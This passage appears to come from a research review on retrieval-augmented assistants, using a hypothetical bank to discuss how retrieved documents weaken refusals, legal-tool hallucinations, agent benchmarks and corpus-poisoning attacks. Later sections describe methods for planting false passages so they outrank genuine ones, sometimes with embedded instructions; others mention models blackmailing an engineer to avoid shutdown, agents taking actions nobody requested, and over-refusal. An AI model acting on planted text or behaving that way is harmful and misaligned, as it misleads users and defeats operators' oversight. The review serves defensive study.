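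They also rewrote pages to remove words about the harmful subject while keeping the warnings. Qwen2.5-7B's probability of opening with a typical refusal word was 83% without a page, 77% with an unrelated page, 18% with the original page and 65% with the rewritten one. In this model, the subject of the page weakened the refusal, and the warnings did little to restore it. Larkfield's page on why banks report deposits could have the same effect.

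### Fetching a page or pasting it in

The 25% figure comes from agents that fetched the page with a tool, but most retrieval systems, like Larkfield's, paste text into the prompt. Nawal and colleagues tried both methods with the same pages. The score was 1.80 with no page. Across all five kinds of page, it averaged 2.47 when they pasted the page in and 2.66 when the model fetched it, so most of the increase came from the text and a smaller part from the tool.

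Timing also mattered. When the model fetched the page in response to an innocent instruction and received the harmful request only in the next message, the average was 2.44. Nawal and colleagues attribute the difference between 2.66 and 2.44 to a "commitment bias": a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page is less likely to refuse it afterwards. An extra harmless exchange before the request, with the fetch still tied to it, lowered the score much less. They summarise the rise in harm as

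$$\Delta H = \alpha + \beta B + \gamma s$$

where $\Delta H$ is the increase over the score with no page. $B$ is 1 if the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request and 0 if it does so beforehand. The page's stance $s$ runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for an enabling one, and $\alpha$ is the effect of having any page on the subject. Their averages give 0.22 for $\beta$ and 0.66 for $\gamma$, which leaves about 0.23 for $\alpha$. By this arithmetic, about half of the 0.45-point rise from an opposing page comes from when the model fetched it. An assistant that receives pasted text may therefore show a weaker Safe Source Paradox than the headline figure suggests.

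The formula describes averages and does not explain them. It also shows how much stance matters, since a corpus of warnings is considerably safer than a corpus of instructions, though for most of these models neither was as safe as no page at all. Nawal and colleagues also tried giving six of the models only the five best-matching passages from each page, but this helped little, lowering the average from 2.66 to 2.62.

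Other studies of agents also suggest a change in how the model treats its task. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeSearch* that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search. Harmful answers were also more common when an agent chose to search, but this correlation doesn't prove that searching caused the harm, since an agent may search mainly when it is already inclined to answer. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) examined the internal states of models that write long research reports. Assigning the model the role of researcher suppressed its internal signs of refusal, and dividing the work into steps spread the harm across them.

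### Documents with and without the answer

These studies do not show whether a document does damage because it contains a harmful answer or because it is on a harmful subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the two. They used a model to write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles answered. They then put 346 questions to five small open models under four conditions: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless articles on subjects such as gardening. They gave the models the documents directly, so a poor search could not make a model look safe.

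The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

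These percentages measure how often the answer matched the one in the article. Three safety classifiers separately voted on whether each answer was harmful, and they flagged a smaller share. Some accurate answers described historical events, for example, and others included a note that the information was for education only. Indira Saravanan and Fraser think the classifiers missed some harmful answers.

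According to the classifiers' votes, every model gave harmful answers most often when it had the article with the answer, and random articles were the safest overall. With on-topic articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. In one case, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When it had on-topic articles, it wrote that they didn't contain the details, then offered its own list. This is the second of the two patterns that An and colleagues describe.

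All the articles came from Wikipedia, and nobody had planted any of them. A corpus that nobody has tampered with can therefore still contain answers that an operator would not want its assistant to give.

### Does it matter what the model retrieves?

Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". If so, Larkfield could do little about it by choosing different documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's results suggest the opposite, since the same model, asked the same question, might give a harmful answer 1% or 91% of the time, depending on the articles.

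Yu and colleagues conclude more than their experiment shows. They used one model, LLaMA3.2-3B, and varied how many documents it retrieved and how accurately it searched. A single document caused most of the decline, and retrieving up to ten documents in each of four rounds caused only a little more. Improving the searches to find 50% of the relevant documents in a standard test, up from 17%, did not make the agent less safe. But the agent based its searches on the harmful request, so the documents were presumably on a similar subject to the request, and Yu and colleagues did not compare them with unrelated ones.

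Nawal and colleagues did make that comparison, and unrelated pages brought the average score down from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the 1.80 for no page. Many of the unrelated pages covered harmful subjects, including malware for cash machines, production of the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux. So even instructions for one harmful act did not generally weaken a model's refusal to help with another. The two sets of results are consistent if the number and accuracy of documents matter little but their subject matters a great deal.

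A smaller disagreement remains over documents that are on topic but lack the answer. An et al. and Nawal et al. found that such documents usually increased harm, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser found no increase in three of their five models.

The difference between agents and pasted text cannot explain this, because An and colleagues also pasted in their paragraphs and still saw large increases. The instructions are not a convincing explanation either, because An and colleagues, like Indira Saravanan and Fraser, told models to use only the documents.

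The judges probably affect the size of the results more than their direction. In the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, the two classifiers that agreed most had a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The other pairs scored 0.47 and 0.48. But the general pattern across the four conditions held for each classifier. Nawal and colleagues had people and a second model rescore samples of their answers and found no consistent bias in GPT-4o's scores.

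The requests are a better candidate explanation. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for particular facts from particular articles. A small model may never have learned those facts, in which case it could not supply them from memory. They also left out requests to write harmful content. Many HarmBench requests, such as the bomb threat, need no special knowledge. Nawal and colleagues tested which requests Qwen2.5-14B could fulfil from memory once they had removed its tendency to refuse. With an opposing page, its average score was 4.15 on the requests it could fulfil from memory and 2.25 on the rest.

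The choice of models probably matters as well. Three models appear in both studies, and they reacted to Nawal and colleagues' opposing pages much as they did to Indira Saravanan and Fraser's on-topic articles without the answer. Qwen2.5-7B became more harmful in both cases and Gemma-3-12B in neither. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose slightly but not reliably with opposing pages, and did not rise with the on-topic articles. The match is only partial, because in Nawal and colleagues' study, pages that discussed the subject without providing what the request asked for raised the scores of both Gemma and Llama by about 0.4 points. Four of the eight models in that study belong to the Qwen2.5 family. An opposing page raised their average score by 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four. An and colleagues' result for Llama-3-8B fits less well, since the closely related Llama-3.1-8B showed no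 such weakness in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, though the different questions may explain this.

### Unwilling or unable to answer

The low rates with random articles may be less reassuring than they look for operators with narrow corpora. A bank's documents contain nothing about explosives, so a question about explosives would retrieve only irrelevant passages. A model given those passages may decline because it is unwilling to help or because it cannot find the answer, and the two reasons have different consequences.

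Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a model to sort refusals by reason. Refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic articles and even more common with random ones. In one example, they asked Phi-4 about a book's method for causing fatal car accidents. Without documents, Phi-4 declined because the request was harmful. With articles about gardening, it declined because the articles did not mention the book.

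Both replies are safe, but the second depends on the corpus staying as it is. Suppose Larkfield's assistant declines the question about splitting deposits because it finds nothing relevant. The compliance team then adds a training manual that describes how money launderers split deposits, so that staff can recognise it. The assistant can now find the answer, and only the model's training to refuse can prevent it from giving that answer to a customer. Ministral-3-8B gave the harmful answer to 0.9% of questions when given random articles and 90.7% when given the relevant one. Larkfield could use access rights to keep the manual out of customers' searches, which would be better than relying on the model to refuse.

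A model can also seem safe because it is bad at using documents. In An and colleagues' tests, Gemma-7B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 3.4% to 2.2% when it was given harmless paragraphs. But it also refused many harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, because it was failing to use them. A model that used documents better and was just as willing to answer harmful requests might have given more unsafe answers.

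The wording of a refusal doesn't reliably show the reason for it. Human reviewers agreed with the model's sorting about 85% of the time. When they disagreed, it was usually because the model had apologised for lacking the right documents and then answered from general knowledge, which the reviewers didn't count as a refusal. An instruction to use only the documents therefore prevents a model from answering only to the extent that the model obeys it.

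To test whether an assistant will refuse a harmful request, a tester has to give it documents that contain the answer, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser do in their second condition. If the tester uses only the operator's current corpus, the assistant may fail to answer because the information is missing.

Retrieved text can also lead models to refuse harmless requests. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) studies this problem. A Larkfield customer who asks how a common scam works, in order to avoid it, might be refused. Counting only refusals of harmful requests would miss such cases.

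### Choosing a model by its behaviour without retrieval

An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. This would help operators, because developers publish far more safety tests of models without documents than with them.

The evidence supports the rule only loosely. Phi-4-14B was the safest of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's five models both with and without documents, and Llama-3.1-8B came second. Phi-4-mini was the safest of the eight that Nawal and colleagues tested in both settings. But Qwen-2.5-7B was third of five without documents and last when given either the answer or on-topic articles. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-14B fell from second to sixth with documents, while Gemma-3-12B rose from last to third.

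The rule is least useful among models that seem equally safe. Without documents, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of An and colleagues' questions. With harmless paragraphs, the rate rose to 7.9% for Llama-3-8B and 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An operator choosing between the two models would not have seen this difference in a test without retrieval.

Nawal and colleagues also tested six closed models, which are available only as a service. Opposing pages raised the average score of all six, by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. Claude had refused every request in this test without a page, so even its small rise meant a few new failures. These averages exclude requests for copyrighted text, on which four of the six models became much less compliant, by at least 1.75 points,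 perhaps because the pages discussed copyright enforcement rather than the requested work.

The newest closed models in any of these experiments date from 2025, several generations behind those that companies deploy at the end of 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study is from September 2026, but they tested no commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. They ask researchers with internal access to run the tests and publish the results. The smaller effects in larger Gemma models and in most of the closed models give some reason to expect that current frontier models lose less safety when they retrieve documents, but they don't show that the loss has disappeared.

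Developers can reduce it through training. Zhan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on both ordinary questions and harmful requests while it used a search engine. They rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions and safe, helpful responses to harmful requests, and penalised unsafe searches. Harmful answers fell by more than 90% across three sets of harmful requests, and the model still answered ordinary questions about as well as one trained only for usefulness. Larkfield rents its model, so it cannot repeat this training, but it can ask a supplier whether the model's safety training included retrieved documents.

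## Tests of corpora built to guide an assistant

Those experiments used Wikipedia articles and web pages that nobody had chosen to suit an assistant. Legal publishers choose their documents and pay lawyers to write, check and update them. They now sell assistants that answer from these documents, so their products are a good place to look for evidence on whether careful curation can keep an assistant reliable.

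Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, made an unusually clear claim for curation. It advertised that its assistant CoCounsel did not make up facts, because controls required it to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all", according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). If that were true, CoCounsel would answer correctly whenever its documents contained the answer and otherwise decline.

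### When the documents do not contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used general rather than legal questions to test whether models decline to answer when they should. They call a context sufficient if the information in it supports some plausible answer to the question. When Larkfield's software found the fee table but missed the page on exchange-rate margins, the assistant's context was relevant but not sufficient, because it could not work out the full cost. A context can also be sufficient but wrong, as last year's fee table would be.

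Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted questions from three public test sets by this definition. It matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. In one test set, Musique, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context, even though the set supplies its own passages.

Models declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is the intended effect of retrieval, since overall accuracy improved. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

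They also answered correctly between 35% and 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from training, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the documents supplied part of the needed information and the model supplied the rest. A rule that stopped the assistant from answering whenever its documents fell short would lose all of these correct answers. Larkfield might accept that loss, because a customer asking about fees cannot tell whether a guess is correct.

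Training models to decline had mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 3 on examples whose answer was "I don't know", which could make it decline more often but at the cost of correct answers. They had more success with a separate check that leaves the model alone. It estimates the probability that an answer is wrong as

$$h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 s + w_2 p)}}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, $p$ is the model's own estimate that its answer is correct, and the weights $w$ come from past examples. The software withholds the answer when $h$ is above a limit that the operator chooses. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on one test set, with about 70% of questions answered, this improved accuracy by more than 5% over a check that used only the model's confidence. For Gemma 27B on Musique, it made no difference. The models are old, so their rates of declining say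 little about current products, but an operator can add such a check to a model it only rents.

### Assistants with expert-written libraries

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial legal research products. Two of them, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and AI-Assisted Research on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service, search large collections of cases and statutes. The third, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, searches only a library of about 90,000 guides and other resources by the company's own lawyers.

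The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers pasted each question into each product and graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time.

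The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted it as incomplete if it was a refusal or gave no sources for its main claims. The lower half of the table shows the share of each product's hallucinated answers that they attributed to each cause. One answer could have several causes.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
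|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | Over 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | Over 1 in 6 |
| *Cause:* poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| *Cause:* source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| *Cause:* reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| *Cause:* agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without documents, which is evidence for curation. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy.

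Missing documents mostly led to incomplete answers. Magesh and colleagues attribute Ask Practical Law AI's 62% rate of incomplete answers to its smaller library, which lacks the cases and statutes themselves. It refused to answer the great majority of questions with false assumptions, while the other two products often corrected the mistake. The narrow corpus made the assistant decline more often, as Casetext's claim would suggest, but nearly as many of its remaining answers were hallucinated as were accurate.

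In other cases the right document existed, but the software retrieved the wrong one. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. One bar exam question was about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. A lawyer would have identified the issue as negligence before searching, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

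A source can also match the question but have no legal force, because it comes from the wrong court or a later case has overruled it. Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about deadlines in tax court. Similarity scores don't measure legal force, so an operator would need to label each source with its court, date and current status.

The remaining errors are misreadings. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' property rights in the game Second Life, but the passage described a promise by the game's developer, who was the defendant. Ask Practical Law AI presented an overturned standard for abortion laws as current, while citing three articles that discuss its overturning. The second error may have been a knowledge conflict, since the model was probably trained on decades of legal text supporting the older standard.

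Multiplying each cause's share of hallucinations by the product's hallucination rate gives a rough rate per question. Poor retrieval contributed to a hallucination on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed on about 5% for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw's tool. The two products, both with large collections of primary law, therefore failed to find the right documents about equally often and differed mostly in what the model did with the documents. Westlaw's longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219, also gave it more chances to make a mistake. These estimates rest on small numbers, and the researchers could see which documents each product retrieved but not which passages reached the model.

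Westlaw flags cases that courts have overruled, but Magesh and colleagues noticed that its assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software wrote the answer first and then suppressed citations to flagged cases. If so, the filter left the rule in the answer and removed the reader's only clue that it was out of date. Larkfield would make the same mistake if it hid the link to last year's fee table but still let the model read the table.

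### The vendors' replies and later tests

Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, so the first version of their study covered only Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) published a statement in which the company objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes. The company recommended Westlaw's tool instead and then gave the researchers access to it. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that Westlaw's tool hallucinated at double the rate of the LexisNexis product.

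Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing, in which two lawyers graded each answer, had found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask. It argued that the study included kinds of questions the product rarely or never receives. This is a reasonable objection to using the study's rates as a forecast, and Magesh and colleagues say that they chose difficult questions and were not estimating the error rate in everyday use. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, and it would not have done so even at 90% accuracy.

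LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* emphasised Lexis+ AI's lead over Thomson Reuters and said a newer version addressed many of the problems. It promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. That promise covers little more than whether the linked case exists. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by another judge. LLRX compared archived pages and found that LexisNexis had since changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post about its citations.

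LLRX also calls the Stanford study outdated, and it is right that nobody should apply the 2024 rates to current products. But *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) was still citing the figure of one error in six queries in August 2026. The later tests use different questions and often different products, so none directly measures how much the original three products have improved.

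*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI-testing company Vals AI, is the most useful comparison for judging a curated library. Three specialist legal products and ChatGPT answered 200 questions from law firms, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product wrote them. The legal products generally search only their own databases, while ChatGPT searches the open web. The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy. The legal products scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources, except on questions that required the latest law, where ChatGPT scored higher. Practising lawyers working without AI scored lower overall than all four products.

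In this test, a curated library improved the assistants' citations but not their accuracy. The products also differed in their models and search software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the library's effect. Participation was voluntary, and participants could withdraw before publication. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and that vLex, another large legal publisher, withdrew.

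Most of the products Vals AI tested indicated when they could not find the right documents. ChatGPT did this on eight questions but still answered from its own knowledge, which sometimes earned it partial credit. An operator who wants answers only from approved sources would count those answers as failures.

Westlaw's and LexisNexis's tools did poorly in a different test. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately they could survey state laws on unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was accurate 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%, both worse than a standard RAG system. The tools tested missed relevant provisions and misread exceptions. Surveys across many states are unusually hard, and every participant in Vals AI's study also struggled with the one in that study.

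A small, hand-picked corpus has not solved the problem either. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which could draw on a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including invented citations and a failure to handle legal nuance. "Problems" covers more than false statements, so this figure is not comparable with the Stanford rates. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found mistakes in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

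### Company rules that an agent has to look up

A bank's assistant needs to retrieve rules for its own conduct, such as when it may close an account, as well as facts. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a test of this for Sierra, which makes customer service agents. The test uses an imaginary bank with 698 documents on products, policies and internal procedures. The assistant talks to a simulated customer, searches the documents and uses software tools to change the bank's records. It passes a task only if the records end up exactly right.

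On average, each of the 97 tasks needs about 19 documents and 10 tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to handle the increase first. Many agents instead handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them.

Many of the tools appear only in the documents. For example, an agent cannot freeze a certain kind of card until it finds the page that names the required tool. This gives the corpus unusual control over the agent's actions, but that control depends on software that keeps the tools hidden.

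The table gives the share of tasks that agents passed on a single attempt.

| What the agent had | Result |
|---|---|
| No documents | About 2% on average |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | About 12% at best |
| A search tool | 25.5% at best (GPT-5.2) |
| Exactly the documents the task required | 39.7% at best (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The documents accounted for nearly all of the agents' success. Two of the 97 tasks only check that an agent does not invent missing information, and those two explain the 2%. Selecting documents also helped, since the best agent with a search tool passed twice as many tasks as the best agent given the whole corpus at once.

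Even with the right documents, Claude Opus 4.5 failed most tasks. It failed 75.3% when it searched for itself and 60.3% when Shi and colleagues gave it the documents, so perfect retrieval would have prevented only about a fifth of its failures. In the rest, it had the rules but did not apply them correctly.

The agents were also inconsistent. The highest share of tasks that any agent passed four times out of four was 13.4%, by a version of GPT-5.2 that passed 24.7% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard, that share would have been only 0.4% ($0.247^4$). The agent must therefore have been fairly dependable on some tasks and almost always failed others. An operator can use testing to find the tasks it handles dependably and send the rest to staff.

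Shi and colleagues used models to sort the failures by cause. In about 23%, the agent searched inefficiently or made an assumption instead of asking the customer. In 14.5%, it misjudged how products affect one another, for example by recommending a savings account with a promotional bonus when another account paid more. In about 4%, it trusted a customer's claim without checking it. One customer said the bank had approved all of the disputes, and many agents paid the credits even though the system had just reported that a dispute was still under review. For Larkfield, wrongly paying money would be much worse than recommending the second-best savings account, but both count as failed tasks in the test. The pass rates therefore understate how often agents obeyed the bank's rules.

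Newer models do much better with the same documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* is 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. The best score has doubled since March 2026. Some of the increase may come from changes in how the testers let agents search, but most probably comes from the models. GPT-5.5 made half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2, and it searched again when a customer brought up something new, such as a medical emergency.

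Sierra also found that many models completed the correct actions and then took others that nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a replacement card. A document explaining how to file a dispute makes that action possible, but whether the agent stops at the right point depends on the model. Sierra found that Claude Opus 4.7 was better at stopping than Opus 4.6.

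Larkfield could store safety rules in its corpus in the same way, for example as a page telling the assistant not to help customers avoid reporting requirements. Such a rule would work only if the search found the page whenever a customer made such a request, even in innocent terms, and the model treated the page as binding. A short rule that must always apply therefore belongs in the standing instruction.

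### Choosing what a model learns

Developers can also curate the text a model learns from. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, tested this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They filtered the training data to remove dangerous knowledge. The resulting models lacked that knowledge but could still use it when someone supplied it in the context.

The previous section described the reverse problem, in which models with harmless documents gave harmful answers from what they had learned in training. Both follow from the fact that a model has two stores of information. If $K$ is its parametric knowledge and $D_k$ the set of retrieved documents, a piece of information $f$ is available to the model when

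$$f \in K \cup D_k$$

Filtering the training data removes $f$ from $K$, and curating the corpus keeps it out of $D_k$, but neither affects the other store. Even if Larkfield's supplier had removed every description of how to split deposits from the training data, the assistant could still retrieve one from the bank's own training manual. The customer's question can also contain $f$, since a user can paste a document into the conversation.

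Documents used in training can also change how a model behaves. In earlier tests, models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by training older Claude models on several kinds of material. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in one such test to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

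Training data and a retrieval corpus therefore affect conduct differently. The advice and stories that Kutasov and colleagues used in training changed the model's behavior in situations very different from the ones they described, and the model did not need to retrieve them. A copy of the constitution in an operator's corpus would affect the assistant only when the software retrieved it, and then only as information.

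Larkfield cannot train its model, but suppliers may eventually offer operators some control over the knowledge stored in the model itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a training method that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules, which a developer can switch on or off. A supplier could then switch off the modules a bank doesn't need before renting it the model. The bank would still have to keep the same knowledge out of its documents.

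## Experiments that plant false documents in the corpus

The assistants in the previous section made mistakes even though their companies had chosen the documents. An attacker who can add a document can choose which mistake the assistant makes. The fraudster who posts a false fraud hotline number on Larkfield's customer forum doesn't alter the model or delete any of the bank's own pages.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG*. For the attack to succeed, the planted text must rank among the top $k$ results, which they call the retrieval condition, and the model must give the attacker's answer once it reads the text, which they call the generation condition.

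Planted texts worked best when they both matched the question and supported the false answer. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, texts that merely repeated the question were always among the top five results, but they produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The retriever returned only about half of the false passages that weren't written to match the question, which limited their success rate to 69%. Texts that combined the repeated question with a false passage succeeded on 97% of questions.

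In the main test, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions. They repeated the test with HotpotQA, whose questions require a model to combine several passages, and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages. The three corpora held between 2.7 million and 8.8 million genuine passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions in the first set, 99% in HotpotQA and 91% in MS-MARCO. Across eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. The attacker in these tests could not see the corpus, the retriever or the model. A larger corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages offered no more protection, with success rates of at least 94%.

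Two systems that check whether retrieved passages are relevant still gave the false answer 73% to 87% of the time. This check does little against planted text that is relevant. An agent that ran its own searches gave the false answer less often, 52% to 72% of the time, perhaps because its search terms differed from the original question.

These high rates may reflect how many planted texts the model read rather than how persuasive they were. The retriever returned five passages and the attacker had planted five, so about 96% of the passages the model read on Natural Questions were planted. The experiment shows how easily planted text can fill the search results, but it hardly tests what a model does when it reads a mix of genuine and planted passages. The attack succeeded less often when Zou and colleagues had the retriever return more than five passages, so that some genuine ones appeared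 too.

### Rank matters and share does not

Five texts in a corpus of 2.7 million make up about 0.0002% of it. Even that small a share can do harm, because a retriever selects texts without regard to how much of the corpus an attacker has written.

Suppose a customer asks Larkfield's assistant, "What number do I call to report fraud?" The retriever searches a corpus of 10,000 passages and gives the model the three with the highest scores. The planted post scores 0.86, the bank's contact page 0.84, a page on stolen cards 0.79 and a page on scam emails 0.77, so the model receives all but the last. Larkfield then adds 990,000 passages from old annual reports to the corpus, none of which scores above 0.50 for this question. The planted post's share of the corpus falls from 0.01% to 0.0001%, but the model still receives the same three passages.

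A large share can be just as irrelevant. If the fraudster had planted 5,000 posts about travel insurance in the original corpus, they would have made up a third of it without ever appearing in answer to a question about the hotline. Ignoring ties, a planted text $p$ reaches the model when

$$\left|\{d \in \mathcal{D} : \sigma(E(q),E(d)) > \sigma(E(q),E(p))\}\right| < k$$

or, in words, when fewer than $k$ documents score higher than it does. Larkfield could push the post out of the results with three pages about the hotline that score above 0.86, but not with any number of pages about something else.

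A bigger corpus gives some protection, because a few of the extra passages will be on the same subject as the planted text. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) planted one text for each of 3,452 questions and enlarged the corpus from 100,000 passages to 21 million. This cut the planted texts' share of the corpus by a factor of more than 200, from 3.45% to 0.016%, but the attack's success rate fell by less than a third, from 59.8% to 41.5%.

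### From five documents to one

An attacker may not be able to plant five coordinated texts for every question, so later researchers tried using fewer. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack that plants a single document and also works on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

Two groups studied how a single passage can argue against the correct answer. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) used passages of up to 100 words that name the correct answer and dismiss it as a misconception. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a model invent events that supposedly made the correct answer obsolete, and attribute the new answer to a list of authorities.

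Qian focused on making the text look natural. The method edits a genuine passage so that it still ranks well after the attacker adds a false claim, and rejects edits that make the wording too unusual. Ten annotators flagged 14.7% of these passages as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages and 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's. With 150 passages of each kind, the difference between Qian's passages and the genuine ones could be due to chance. But the attacker needs access to the retriever's internals, which PoisonedRAG does not require. When Qian tried the same texts on five other retrievers, the average success rate fell from 57.5% to 39.3%.

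Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, planted two documents per question that together imply a false answer, though neither states it. In their example, the question is who won the 2018 football World Cup (France). One text says that Argentina won a different tournament, and the other says that the same team won that tournament and the World Cup. A model that reads both can wrongly infer that Argentina won the World Cup, but a person screening either text alone would not find that claim.

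The table gives each attack's success rate, meaning the share of target questions on which the assistant gave the attacker's answer.

| Attack | Texts planted per question | Passages the model reads | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 5 | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 88–99% |
| DenialRAG | 1 | 5 | Eight, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 | 31–94% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | 5 | Four with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61–91% |
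| SilentRetrieval | 1 | 5 | Four, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 | 49–58% |
| InceptionRAG | 2 | 10 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Grok 4 Fast | 80–90% |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because some of the tests were much easier than others. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 honest passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half of what the model read was planted text, some of it written for other questions. For MS-MARCO, they indexed 9,139 honest passages. Planted text reached the top five for only 66% of those questions, and the success rate was 61% to 63%. Their results are better evidence of how small models respond to a false story than of how likely retrieval is to find one in a large corpus.

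Zhang and colleagues instead let their attacker test wordings on the live system, up to 25 times per question, before planting anything. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MS-MARCO, the attack succeeded 83.3% of the time with this step and 22% without it. The planted texts also carried short labels that claimed authority or told the model how to connect the two documents, so the attack is partly an indirect prompt injection. Without the labels, the attack succeeded 28% to 66% of the time.

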